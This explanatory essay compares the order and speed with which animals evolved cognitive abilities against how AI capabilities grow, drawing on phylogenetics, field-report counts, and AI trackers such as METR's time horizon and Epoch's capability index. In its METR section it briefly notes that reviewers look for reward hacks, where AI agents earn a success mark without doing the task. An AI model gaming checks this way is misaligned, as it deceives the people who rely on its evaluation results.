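# Comparing the evolution of animal intelligence with the growth of AI capabilities: methods and limits

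## The proposal to compare animal evolution with AI progress

Animals acquired their mental abilities over hundreds of millions of years, while AI systems acquired theirs over a few decades. Some AI forecasters have asked whether AI systems gain abilities in the same order as animals did, or along a similar curve. If they do, forecasters might be able to use the later stages of animal evolution to learn something about AI systems that nobody has built yet. If they don't, the comparison no longer supports the fairly natural intuition that AI has reached the level of insects and will reach that of mice and monkeys next.

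Here, a *trajectory* is a record of which abilities appear, in what order and at what level, as time or resources increase. A *task* is a specific action under stated conditions, such as flying back to a feeder after being moved a hundred metres. An *ability* is a general capacity, such as navigation, inferred from success on several tasks.

A short, unsigned research proposal from 2019 states the question most directly. Its author is Tegan McCaslin, a researcher who had recently left AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop. The evidence is her grant application, part of which the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), a charitable fund in the effective altruism movement, reprinted in a write-up of its grants. The application lists five possible projects, with this question first, and links to the proposal for more detail on the first two.

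McCaslin received $30,000 for independent research into AI forecasting and strategy, paid out on 21 March 2019 according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grants page. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, wrote that he had not looked into her research in any depth, though the little he had read looked promising. He mainly wanted to give a researcher who had already shown trustworthiness and skill money to live on while she found the right place to work, rather than to endorse this particular comparison. Her application left the choice of project open until she had run pilot tests of several hours. Besides this comparison, the candidates included two closely related projects: estimating how much computation evolution used to produce intelligence, and benchmarking AI against insects. When Habryka later explained a second grant, of $40,000, he mentioned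 early drafts in which she compared evolutionary optimization with deep learning.

### The concepts behind the comparison

*Natural selection* is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a trait affects survival and reproduction. Biologists cannot watch extinct animals behave, so they use a *phylogeny*, the family tree of species. If nearly every living branch of a family shares an ability, the common ancestor probably had it too. A *neuron* is a nerve cell that passes signals to other cells, and a *synapse* is the junction where a signal passes from one cell to the next. Much of an animal's learning consists of changes in the strength of its synapses.

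A neural network is a computer program loosely inspired by this arrangement. It passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives. The *parameters* are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. Large language models often have billions or trillions of them, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the network does better on its training data.

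Researchers measure the computation used to train an AI model in floating point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists FLOP as a common measure of this computation. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes FLOP, which is a quantity, from FLOP per second (FLOP/s), a rate that is easily confused with it. A machine running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a day, which has 86,400 seconds, performs 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. *Training compute* is a total, whereas estimates of what a computer would need to do a brain's work are usually rates, so comparing them requires choosing a length of time.

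### How the comparison would run

McCaslin's first step is for a researcher to review published reports of behaviour in organisms ranging from plants, which she counts as minimally cognitive, to relatively sophisticated ones such as bees. This upper limit fits her plan to check early evolution against AI before drawing conclusions from later evolution. Bees are a slightly awkward place to stop, though, because simple animals did not all evolve early. Bees are simple compared with monkeys, but they appeared long after the ancestors of birds and mammals had diverged.

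Ideally, the researcher would then score each organism on abilities such as memory or planning. McCaslin doubts this would be easy, and she thinks AI systems pose the same difficulty, since in both cases observers see only performance on tasks. She proposes instead to measure how often different sorts of complex behaviour occur and plot those frequencies against what she calls scaling factors or scaling parameters. *Scaling variable* is a clearer term, because "parameter" already has a meaning in AI. She lists neuron count and other features of the brain, evolutionary time, selection pressure, and how long an individual takes to develop.

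For AI, the researcher would sort tasks into categories, grade them by complexity, and plot them against model size, training compute and human research time. The last step is to compare the two sets of plots. McCaslin expects this comparison to be somewhat subjective because the tasks people train models to do correspond poorly to what organisms evolved to do.

The design has another mismatch, which she doesn't discuss. The vertical axis measures the frequency of behaviours for animals but a grade of complexity for AI. Putting both on one chart would require grading the animal behaviours on the same scale as the AI ones. No ready-made scale in 2019 covered both a plant turning toward light and a program translating French, and there still seems to be none. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) write that no unified framework exists for comparing natural and artificial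 cognition. They propose one that treats cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, and they apply it to cells, brains and artificial agents.

The horizontal axes also need care. McCaslin suggests that some of the biological variables are direct analogues of AI variables, but she does not say which ones correspond. Model size usually means the number of parameters, and since a parameter sets the strength of a connection, its closest biological analogue is the number of synapses, although the number of neurons may seem the obvious match. Plants have zero neurons, so they could not be plotted on a logarithmic axis of neuron count.

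Training compute is harder to match to a biological quantity. As Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe it, evolutionary pressure acts on the genetic information that produces a brain, and the new brain then does its own learning. AI training could therefore correspond to evolution, to the learning of a single animal, or to some mixture. Training compute would be compared with the whole evolutionary history of the species in the first case, and with something closer to development length in the second, so a researcher who chooses a pairing is also assuming an answer about what training represents. The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes the same two layers as an "outer" algorithm, natural selection, which edits the brain through the genome, and an "inner" algorithm, which the brain itself runs. It argues against extending that parallel all the way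 to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### A trial run with monkeys and parrots

McCaslin had by then done a small study similar to the biological half of the plan. AI Impacts published it in February 2019 as *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence*. It gives some idea of what doing the larger project would be like.

She chose two primates and two parrots. The squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw have about 3.2 and 3.1 billion neurons, and the owl monkey and the grey parrot have about half as many, 1.5 and 1.6 billion. She searched English-language journals for reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild, wrote summaries that disguised the species where possible, and had 83 people judge the summaries. A fuller method would have been to count every reported behaviour across many species, as Reader and colleagues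 did for primates in 2011. In their study, species with many reports of one kind of intelligent behaviour tended to have many reports of the other kinds, and the counts correlated at 0.7 with results from laboratory tests.

McCaslin's participants put the two larger-brained animals ahead on balance, mainly because of tool use. They saw no overall advantage for the primates or the birds. A rough behavioural measure therefore rose with neuron count across two lineages that separated more than 300 million years ago and have quite different brain layouts. This is mildly encouraging for the proposal.

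The tool-use result is fragile, however. McCaslin found no reports of wild tool use in owl monkeys or grey parrots and, following the usual convention, scored it as absent, although grey parrots do use tools in captivity. A very large share of her material on the grey parrot came from two sources by one author, and she noticed that ornithologists paid much less attention to vocal communication than primatologists did. With so few observations, a missing report may mean that an animal never does something, or only that nobody watched it for long enough. People like to watch monkeys and parrots, but the proposal would need the same kind of record for much simpler organisms.

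### Why the order of abilities would matter

McCaslin has two reasons for wanting an answer, and one requires stronger evidence than the other. The less demanding reason is that different orderings of AI abilities imply different dangers, so knowing which orderings were likely would help people decide which dangers to prepare for first. She gives no example, but suppose AI systems learn to persuade people long before they can run a chemistry laboratory unaided. Fraud and manipulation would then be the early problem, and there would be time to tighten controls on laboratories. There would not be time for this if the laboratory skills came first.

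Her other, more ambitious reason is that if early biological evolution looked similar enough to the development of machine learning so far, researchers might be able to extrapolate from later biological evolution to later AI. This requires the extra assumption that two processes that were similar for a while will stay similar, which the plots cannot establish.

She acknowledges that the method relies on observations other people have already published, and she expects these to be superficial or missing for many kinds of behaviour. Selection pressure and research time may also be hard to estimate, and she sees a decent chance that nobody could make a compelling case for either similarity or difference. Even a clear answer might not be useful, and she leaves that question to further work by herself or others. AI Impacts took up a broader version of the idea in December 2019. Its *Comparison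 of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* announced a project in progress on problems that both evolution and engineers have faced, such as flight, but had no results. Others have since made narrower comparisons. Shor, for example, compared bees with machine-learning models on classifying images from a few examples.

### Order, shape and speed

McCaslin's proposal conflates several questions about whether the two trajectories match. Trajectories can agree in the *order* in which abilities appear, in the *shape* of the curve relating ability to some scaling variable, or in *speed*, the time each step takes. Agreement in one does not imply agreement in another, and each requires different data.

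| Comparison | Question | Data on animals | Data on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Which ability came first? | Fossils or a phylogeny that place one ability before another | Which system first passed a fixed test of each ability |
| Shape | How does performance rise as resources grow? | Graded scores, plus an estimate of neuron count or another scaling variable | Graded scores, plus parameters or training compute |
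| Speed | How long did each step take? | Dates in years, with their margins of error | Dates in years |

Comparing order is the least demanding method, since it needs only a defensible "before" and "after" for each pair of abilities, not an estimate of neurons or FLOP. But the two orders may not match. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Moravec described rational thinking of the kind used in chess as a newly acquired skill, perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and one at which people are not very good in absolute terms. Machines were already outperforming people at it. Yet he estimated that matching the human retina at its own speed would take the full power of a world-leading supercomputer. Computers therefore got good at chess before vision, although vision evolved much earlier. This one reversed pair shows that machines don't have to follow the animal order, but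 it doesn't settle how the whole list compares.

AI systems could gain abilities in the same order as animals without the relative speed staying constant. Suppose animals gained ability A 600 million years ago, B 500 million years ago and C 300 million years ago, and AI systems gained the same three in 2000, 2010 and 2012. The order matches exactly, but the step from A to B was 10 million times faster in AI, and the step from B to C was 100 million times faster. Nobody could use those figures to date a fourth ability. *More than MACs* (2025) contrasts architectural changes spread over hundreds of millions of years in natural intelligence with rapid ones in AI, but forecasters need to know more than that AI moves faster. They need to know whether the ratio stays roughly constant from one step to the next.

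Animals and AI models could gain abilities in the same order but have differently shaped curves of performance against scale. Suppose that each doubling of neuron count adds about the same amount to an animal's score on a memory task, while AI models score near zero through many doublings of parameters and then improve abruptly. Memory could still hold the same place in both sequences, but someone extrapolating from the animal curve would greatly overestimate how much warning there would be before AI models improved.

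McCaslin's two reasons for comparing animal evolution with AI progress therefore depend on different similarities between them. Preparing for the likelier dangers first requires only that capabilities emerge in a similar order. Projecting how performance will grow with resources also requires growth curves of a similar shape and estimates of scaling variables, which she expects to be hard to get. Predicting dates requires, in addition, a stable ratio between the speeds of the two processes.

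## What the record of animal behaviour and fossils can show

Researchers have three kinds of evidence for the order in which animals gained their abilities. Fossils can be dated but preserve almost no behaviour. Published reports of wild animals cover many species, but very unevenly. Laboratory tests are better controlled, but few species have been given the same one. Field reports and laboratory tests describe only recent animals, so researchers who use them to trace how abilities evolved have to infer what those animals' ancestors could do.

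### What fossils preserve

Brains rot, but a cast of the inside of a skull gives an estimate of the brain's volume. For hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives), the brain record contains little else. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, points out that even the volume often comes from an incomplete skull. Researchers can sometimes study the brain's shape too, but they can't separately measure the cortex, which they most often use to compare living monkeys and apes. Correcting for body size is also difficult, because nutrition and disease affect the body more than the brain.

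Hominins left stone tools, which are datable traces of behaviour, but most animals left nothing so informative. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, cites fossil evidence of small worm-like animals moving over microbial mats on the sea floor in the Ediacaran period, which ended roughly 540 million years ago. This evidence shows that the animals could crawl and perhaps that they followed food, but not whether they remembered where the food had been.

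A few fossils preserve the brain. The 2025 article *Consciousness* uses them to date a rich form of learning to the Cambrian, about 540 to 485 million years ago, because the brain structures behind it in living vertebrates and arthropods first appear in that period. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the structures did the same job then as they do now.

### Living species are not a time series

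Living plants, jellyfish, bees and monkeys share a common ancestor, so their lineages have been evolving for exactly the same length of time. A bee is therefore not an early version of a monkey, and lining up the four does not give a history of intelligence. A simple living animal may resemble an ancient one, or its lineage may have gained and lost abilities along the way. Jellyfish, for example, have had more than 500 million years in which to do so.

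Researchers therefore work from the phylogeny. Bennett sets out the reasoning unusually clearly. To claim that an ability first emerged in the early members of some group, he looks for three things:

- Diverse living branches of the group have the ability, and it depends on neural machinery that they inherited in common.
- Branches that split off before the group arose lack the ability, or achieve it with different machinery.
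- The ability would have been useful to the group's early members, given how they probably lived.

When several histories fit the evidence equally well, Bennett prefers the one with the fewest evolutionary changes, a rule biologists call *parsimony*. Birds and bats both fly with modified front legs, but their last common ancestor had no wings. Most of the related branches have no wings either, so wings more likely evolved twice than evolved once and were then lost many times. Fossils can confirm this for wings, but Bennett considers them much less informative about brain structures.

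The result is a coarse sequence. Bennett proposes 13 hypotheses, each attached to one of a few branching points on the line leading to humans. He places steering towards or away from a stimulus in early *bilaterians*, animals whose bodies have a left and a right side, about 600 million years ago. He places map-based navigation, a sense of how long intervals last, and learning from the absence of an expected event in early vertebrates. The sequence doesn't show which of the abilities at the same branching point came first. Bennett covers only the human line, and he warns against using his hypotheses to compare humans with other living species, because other lineages evolved many of the same abilities independently. He thinks the evidence is quite strong that birds, mammals, and octopuses and their relatives each evolved memory for specific past events separately.

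### How the origin of associative learning moved

*Associative learning* means learning that two events go together, as when a dog learns that a bell precedes food. It is more demanding than *habituation*, in which an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, or *sensitization*, in which it responds more. Researchers have tested for associative learning in a fairly wide range of animals, so it is a good case for judging how far to trust inferences about an ability's origin.

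In 2021, Bennett concluded that associative learning emerged in early bilaterians. He listed evidence of it throughout that group, including in molluscs, flatworms, nematode worms, insects and vertebrates, with very similar molecular mechanisms. The group's nearest relatives are the *cnidarians*, which include jellyfish, corals and sea anemones and have a net of nerve cells but no central brain. Bennett knew of negative results in cnidarians and only one positive report, of a sea anemone that contracted its tentacles in response to a light that predicted a shock. Later work had not replicated that result.

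The cnidarian half of this argument rested on very little testing. In the same year, the animal behaviourist Ken Cheng reviewed cnidarian learning and, according to Scientific American, found only a handful of studies that had tested for associative learning, all on sea anemones. His review, *Learning in Cnidaria*, still counted one well-controlled sea anemone experiment as firm evidence, so two reviewers of much the same literature reached different conclusions.

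*Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis* (Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher, March 2023) reported a more careful test. The researchers gave starlet sea anemones 20 rounds of training over 50 minutes, with a light and a mild electric shock arriving together. Ten minutes later they switched on the light alone, and 72% of the animals retracted, compared with 30% of those that had received the same lights and shocks at different times. This control matters because shocks alone might have made the animals jumpy. The proportion was 11% after training with light only and 8% after shocks only, with 36 animals in each condition. In a second experiment, which used software to measure the animals' length, the difference was smaller (49% compared with 24%), probably because the software missed subtle retractions.

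University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (September 2023) describes how the Caribbean box jellyfish hunts among mangrove roots and judges its distance from a root by how dark the root looks against the water. Rain, algae and waves change this contrast daily, so the animal has to keep relearning it. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* reports that collisions with the tank wall fell from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute during the experiment. Cheng's commentary, *Associative learning* (2023), notes that nobody had previously shown convincingly that a cnidarian could learn to do something for a desired outcome.

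If both cnidarians and bilaterians can learn associations, the simplest history is that their common ancestor could too. This would move the origin of associative learning back by at least one branching point, to before centralized nervous systems. But parsimony favours a single origin only weakly, because it requires one evolutionary change rather than two, and Botton-Amiot and colleagues accept that cnidarians may have evolved the ability separately. Evidence of shared mechanisms would help to settle this, but researchers still disagree about whether cnidarians use dopamine and serotonin as signals in the way bilaterians do.

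The sea anemone is probably better evidence about ancestry than the box jellyfish. Sea anemones have no eyes, and Bennett regards them as the living cnidarians most like the earliest ones. The new learning result in box jellyfish relies on their vision, and Bennett had already set aside their skill at avoiding obstacles because it relies on lens-like eyes that evolved independently. Sea anemones learned even though they wait for food, as early cnidarians probably did. This undermines Bennett's argument that associative learning would have been uniquely useful to animals that actively looked for food. Arguments about what would have been useful to an extinct animal are easy to produce, and probably deserve less weight than the other two conditions.

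The proposed origin of associative learning may change again. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) re-examined Beatrice Gelber's experiments on associative learning in the single-celled *Paramecium*, which most biologists had dismissed. In 2026, Refractor reported that Gershman and his colleagues had found associative learning in *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell about a millimetre long. Opinions differ widely on learning without neurons. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* cites "ample evidence" of habituation and associative learning in organisms that lack them, including bacteria, fungi and plants. If that is right, the plants at the bottom of McCaslin's proposed range are already capable of associative learning, which Bennett treated as an innovation of early bilaterians.

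| Group | Nervous system | Evidence of associative learning |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates, insects, molluscs, flatworms, nematodes | Mostly centralized | Many positive results |
| Brittle stars | Nerve net, no central brain | Positive result in 2023 |
| Sea anemones | Nerve net | Partial evidence from the 1970s and 1980s, stronger in 2023 |
| Box jellyfish | Four small brain-like structures | Positive result in 2023 |
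| *Hydra*, a small freshwater cnidarian | Nerve net | Undetermined |
| Sponges, comb jellies, placozoans | None, or a nerve net in comb jellies | Hardly studied |
| Single-celled organisms | None | Disputed, with a new positive report in 2026 |

Brittle stars, which are relatives of starfish, are more closely related to humans than insects are, according to The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*. Because they are bilaterians, their learning doesn't change where the origin of learning is placed on the evolutionary tree, but it does show that a bilaterian can learn without a central brain.

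When an ability first evolved depends as much on its definition as on the data. *Consciousness* separates limited associative learning from an "unlimited" kind, which researchers have found in all the vertebrates they have tested, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. It infers that the unlimited kind evolved independently two or three times, most recently some 250 million years after the Cambrian. Two researchers could therefore agree on every experiment, yet one could date associative learning to before the first brains and the other could give it several dates spread over a quarter of a billion years, depending on whether they count the limited kind.

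Positive results from laboratory tests of learning can also be hard to reproduce. *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable* (2025) describes nematodes that learned to avoid butanone, an odour they normally like, after smelling it while starved. The effect recurred in six further trials but varied widely in the next seven, sometimes reversing, and changing the agar, the researcher and the worms did not restore it. Negative results can mislead too. *Assessing circuit function in the developing Xenopus tadpole* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers struggled to get reliable associative learning from tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus*. Nobody concludes from this that frogs' ancestors couldn't learn, because so many other vertebrates can. In a little-studied phylum, researchers might well have taken similar results as evidence that the animals couldn't learn.

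### Counting what animals do in the wild

Laboratory work on this scale is slow, and a test that suits one species may be unfair to another. Researchers can instead count reports of what animals have already been seen doing. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles published over 75 years, mostly in four primate journals, for keywords such as "novel" and "traditional". They counted reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extracting hidden food, and took a fifth measure, tactical deception, from an existing collection. This left 62 species with at least one report of some kind. Species with no reports were excluded, even if the reason was that few people had observed them.

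Well-studied species have more reports written about them. To correct for this, Reader and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the number of reports about a species to the number of articles about it in the *Zoological Record*, an index of the zoological literature. A species' score was its distance above or below the line, so a species scored well only if it had more reports than its number of articles would predict.

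The five corrected measures were positively correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.74. A single component, a weighted combination of the five, accounted for 65% of the variation between species. This fell to 53% once the researchers allowed for closely related species not being independent data points. Observers might describe the behaviour of great apes more generously, but the pattern held when the researchers left those species out.

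The link to laboratory performance is somewhat weaker than the 0.7 that AI Impacts gives. In the main comparison, with 18 data points, the component explained 36% of the variance in laboratory scores, a correlation of 0.6. Allowing for relatedness reduces the correlation to about 0.48. The 0.7 may come from a separate analysis of genera, in which laboratory performance had a loading of 0.73 on the shared component. A loading measures how closely a variable follows the component, and this component included the laboratory scores themselves.

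Two of the findings make it hard to extract a sequence. High scores appear in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes, and the most parsimonious explanation is that high intelligence evolved separately in each of the four lineages. If so, there is no single date at which primates became highly intelligent. Reader and colleagues also suspect that larger brains make flexible behaviour more varied and sophisticated, rather than determining whether a broad category such as social learning is present at all. This supports McCaslin's choice to plot frequencies, but it makes abilities hard to order, because an ordering needs each ability to be absent at one point and present at a later one.

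Lefebvre's group does the same kind of counting for birds. A typical entry describes blue tits opening milk bottles on doorsteps in Swaythling, near Southampton, in 1921. By 2013 the collection held more than 2,300 innovations, and a later version, which *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* describes, has over 3,800 field observations from 204 journals. Lefebvre lists 13 known sources of bias, the largest of which is research effort. He thinks researchers can easily correct for them by including the most important ones in the statistics. The corrected counts agree with some experiments, including tests across seven bird families of how quickly birds adapt when a choice is no longer rewarded.

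The raw counts need a lot of correction. Common chimpanzees account for 60% of recorded primate innovations. Macaques rank near the top on raw numbers but drop out of the leading group after correction for research effort. Birds have fewer than 100 reports of social learning about food, against more than 2,300 innovations, whereas primates have about equal numbers of each. Birds may rarely learn from one another in the wild, or ornithologists may rarely report it, and we can't tell which from the counts alone. Coverage of primates is patchy too. *Integrating culture into primate conservation* (2025) finds reports of cultural variation in only 21 of 719 recognized primate species and subspecies.

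### The AI Impacts study of parrots and monkeys

McCaslin's 2019 study for AI Impacts examined a small sample more closely. She could use only species with a known neuron count, and only five such primates fell in the range where bird and primate counts overlap. Three of these had few behavioural reports, which left the squirrel monkey and the owl monkey. For the smaller-brained bird, she chose the grey parrot over the rook because it separated from the macaw about 30 million years ago, roughly when the two monkeys separated. To get enough material, she included the whole genus of each species. This loosened the match on neuron count a little, since brains in the macaw genus range from about 12 to 25 grams.

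McCaslin sorted the reports into eight categories: tool use, navigation, choice of shelter, group life, mating, care of young, play and avoiding predators. Participants rated how cognitively complex each animal's behaviour sounded, then how much each category revealed about intelligence. Twelve online workers and a panel of six, which included McCaslin and several AI researchers, took a pilot version. The panel put the owl monkey clearly last and generally placed the squirrel monkey slightly ahead of the macaw.

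For the final survey she cut the categories to four and recruited 104 online workers. She excluded those who had misunderstood the instructions and based the published scores on the remaining 77. AI Impacts' summary gives 83 participants without explaining the figure, which is probably the 77 plus the panel of six.

The larger-brained animals' advantage came almost entirely from tool use. In that category, the squirrel monkey outscored the owl monkey by 3.7 points and the macaw outscored the grey parrot by 3.6, while the two larger-brained animals, the squirrel monkey and the macaw, scored about the same. No difference in the other categories exceeded 1.5 points. The larger-brained animals averaged about half a point more than the smaller-brained ones on social behaviour but half a point less on navigation and shelter, where the owl monkey outscored the macaw, which has twice as many neurons.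 McCaslin found too little about owl monkeys' care of young to include them in that category, and the other three animals scored about the same.

The tool-use scores depend on McCaslin's convention of scoring unreported tool use as absent. She invites readers who dislike this convention to treat the scores of the owl monkey and the grey parrot as lower bounds. Both animals are more wary of new objects than squirrel monkeys and macaws are, and both are less well studied in the wild than squirrel monkeys. But macaws are no better studied than grey parrots and still have reports of tool use, so a lack of study can't easily explain the whole difference. AI Impacts thinks the gap may also have been inflated because participants were comparing a description of a clever act with a statement that there was none.

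Unlike Reader and colleagues, McCaslin (2019), in *Primates vs birds*, did not correct numerically for research effort. She wrote that her coverage "fell well short of adequate in some categories" and that she had not validated the method. She thought the damage was limited because scientists prefer to study the most complex behaviour, which is often the most revealing. This is plausible for parrots and monkeys, but less so for the simpler organisms in her later proposal.

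### How much a missing report tells us

Suppose that a species uses tools, and that any one field study has a 5% chance of recording it. If there are 20 independent studies, the chance that none of them records it is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. For a second species with the same habit and 100 independent studies, the chance is only 0.6%. Someone reading the two literatures might well conclude that one species uses tools and the other doesn't.

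A lack of reports is still evidence that a species does not use tools. Suppose each study has a 5% chance of recording tool use in a species that does use them. A researcher who began with even odds that the species uses tools should lower the probability to about 26% after 20 studies without a sighting. It takes 59 studies to bring the chance that all of them miss the behaviour below 5%. These figures assume that the studies are independent, which real studies rarely are. Two papers by one author at one site, roughly the situation for the grey parrot, may contain little more information than one.

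The errors also accumulate over a sequence of abilities. If an animal has five abilities, each equally hard to spot and each covered by 20 independent studies that could have detected it, the chance that the literature records all five is only about 11%. Correcting for research effort helps with frequencies, because it shows when an animal has fewer reports than expected, but it can't supply an observation where none exists. An ordering built from the literature will therefore tend to make rare and inconspicuous behaviours look as if they evolved later, or in fewer lineages, than they did.

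### Giving many species the same test

A better method is to set many species the same problem rather than rely on what observers happened to notice. Lefebvre names emus and ostriches among the birds with poor cognitive skills. But *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (2025) reports that some palaeognaths, the group that includes emus and ostriches, found new ways to solve an unfamiliar foraging task. Birds with a poor record in the wild can therefore still show an ability when tested, though this result does not show that emus match crows.

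Giving several species the same test can also check whether counts of reported innovations reflect problem-solving ability. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024) describes giving passerines (perching birds) the same set of puzzles, such as tearing foil off a container or pulling a stick to bring food within reach. Species with more reports of new foraging techniques in the wild did better. This supports using the counts for birds that people watch a lot, but it is unclear how well they work for other animals.

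The most organized effort to compare cognition across species has been in primates. In *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research*, Altschul, Beran and colleagues (2019) gave 176 primates from 12 species at 11 sites the same memory task, recalling where a reward was hidden after a delay of up to 30 seconds. Unlike field reports, this gives graded scores that researchers can compare between species. Even with 11 sites, the study covered only one ability in one group of animals. A biological trajectory running from plants to bees would need comparable data for several abilities, on organisms that have no hands and in some cases no neurons.

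## How AI abilities are tracked over time

AI researchers can directly test the ancestors of today's systems, which biologists can't do with animals. If somebody has kept a copy of a language model from 2020, a researcher can run it on a test written in 2026. The record of AI abilities is therefore much denser than the record of animal abilities, though it also has gaps.

To build a machine trajectory, a researcher would:

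1. Choose tasks to represent each ability.
2. Fix the score that counts as a pass before looking at any results.
3. Collect scores for as many models as possible.
4. Record the release date, training compute and number of parameters of the first model to pass each ability's tasks.
5. Put the abilities in order.

The fourth step is complicated because the first model to pass a test isn't always the one that needs the least training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is the first to pass a planning test, in 2024, and a better-designed model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP passes it a year later. The ability first appeared in 2024, but 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP was enough to produce it. A plot of abilities against compute therefore needs to use the smallest training run that passes. Training compute figures are also scarce for closed commercial models, especially recent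 ones.

The best-known trackers don't list abilities at all. They give each model a single number.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the horizon is not how long a model can work unattended, as people often assume.

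METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for *reward hacks*, attempts that earned the mark without doing the job. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

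Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>. For 80% success, the expression in brackets is 1/4, so a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if β is 1, but about 38 minutes if β is 0.5.

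A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every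 3.6 months.

The working-week figure is less reliable than the doubling time. METR's previous set of 228 tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The new set has longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their human times as estimates. Even in the older set, experts supplied the human time for 29% of tasks because too few people had completed them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the growth rate would stay the same. The analysis could not rule out that stronger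 professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone comparing the horizon's growth curve with one for animals could mistake the effect of this flat stretch in difficulty for a burst of progress.

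### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI says its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. No single benchmark stays useful long enough to track years of progress, so the index uses models tested on several to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is harder. Epoch AI can then place a model tested only on the second on the same scale as the others.

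A single statistical model estimates a capability for each AI model, along with a difficulty and a steepness for each benchmark. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. It rates only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. It refits the whole index when new results come in, so an older model's score can shift slightly even without new data about that model.

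OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scores 136.6 on the index (90% interval 133.0 to 138.0). OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). Both are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that these two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, led the index in November 2026. Extrapolating the trend of 14 points a year from o1-mini would put the leaders at about 167, but this is not a published score.

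When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is fairly close to METR's own figure. The agreement is reassuring, but both groups test many of the same models on similar computer-based work, so they could be missing the same things.

Other measures give conflicting evidence about whether progress has sped up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, depart from their earlier trend, while ECI does not. METR tentatively attributes this difference to variation in how much models gain from writing longer outputs.

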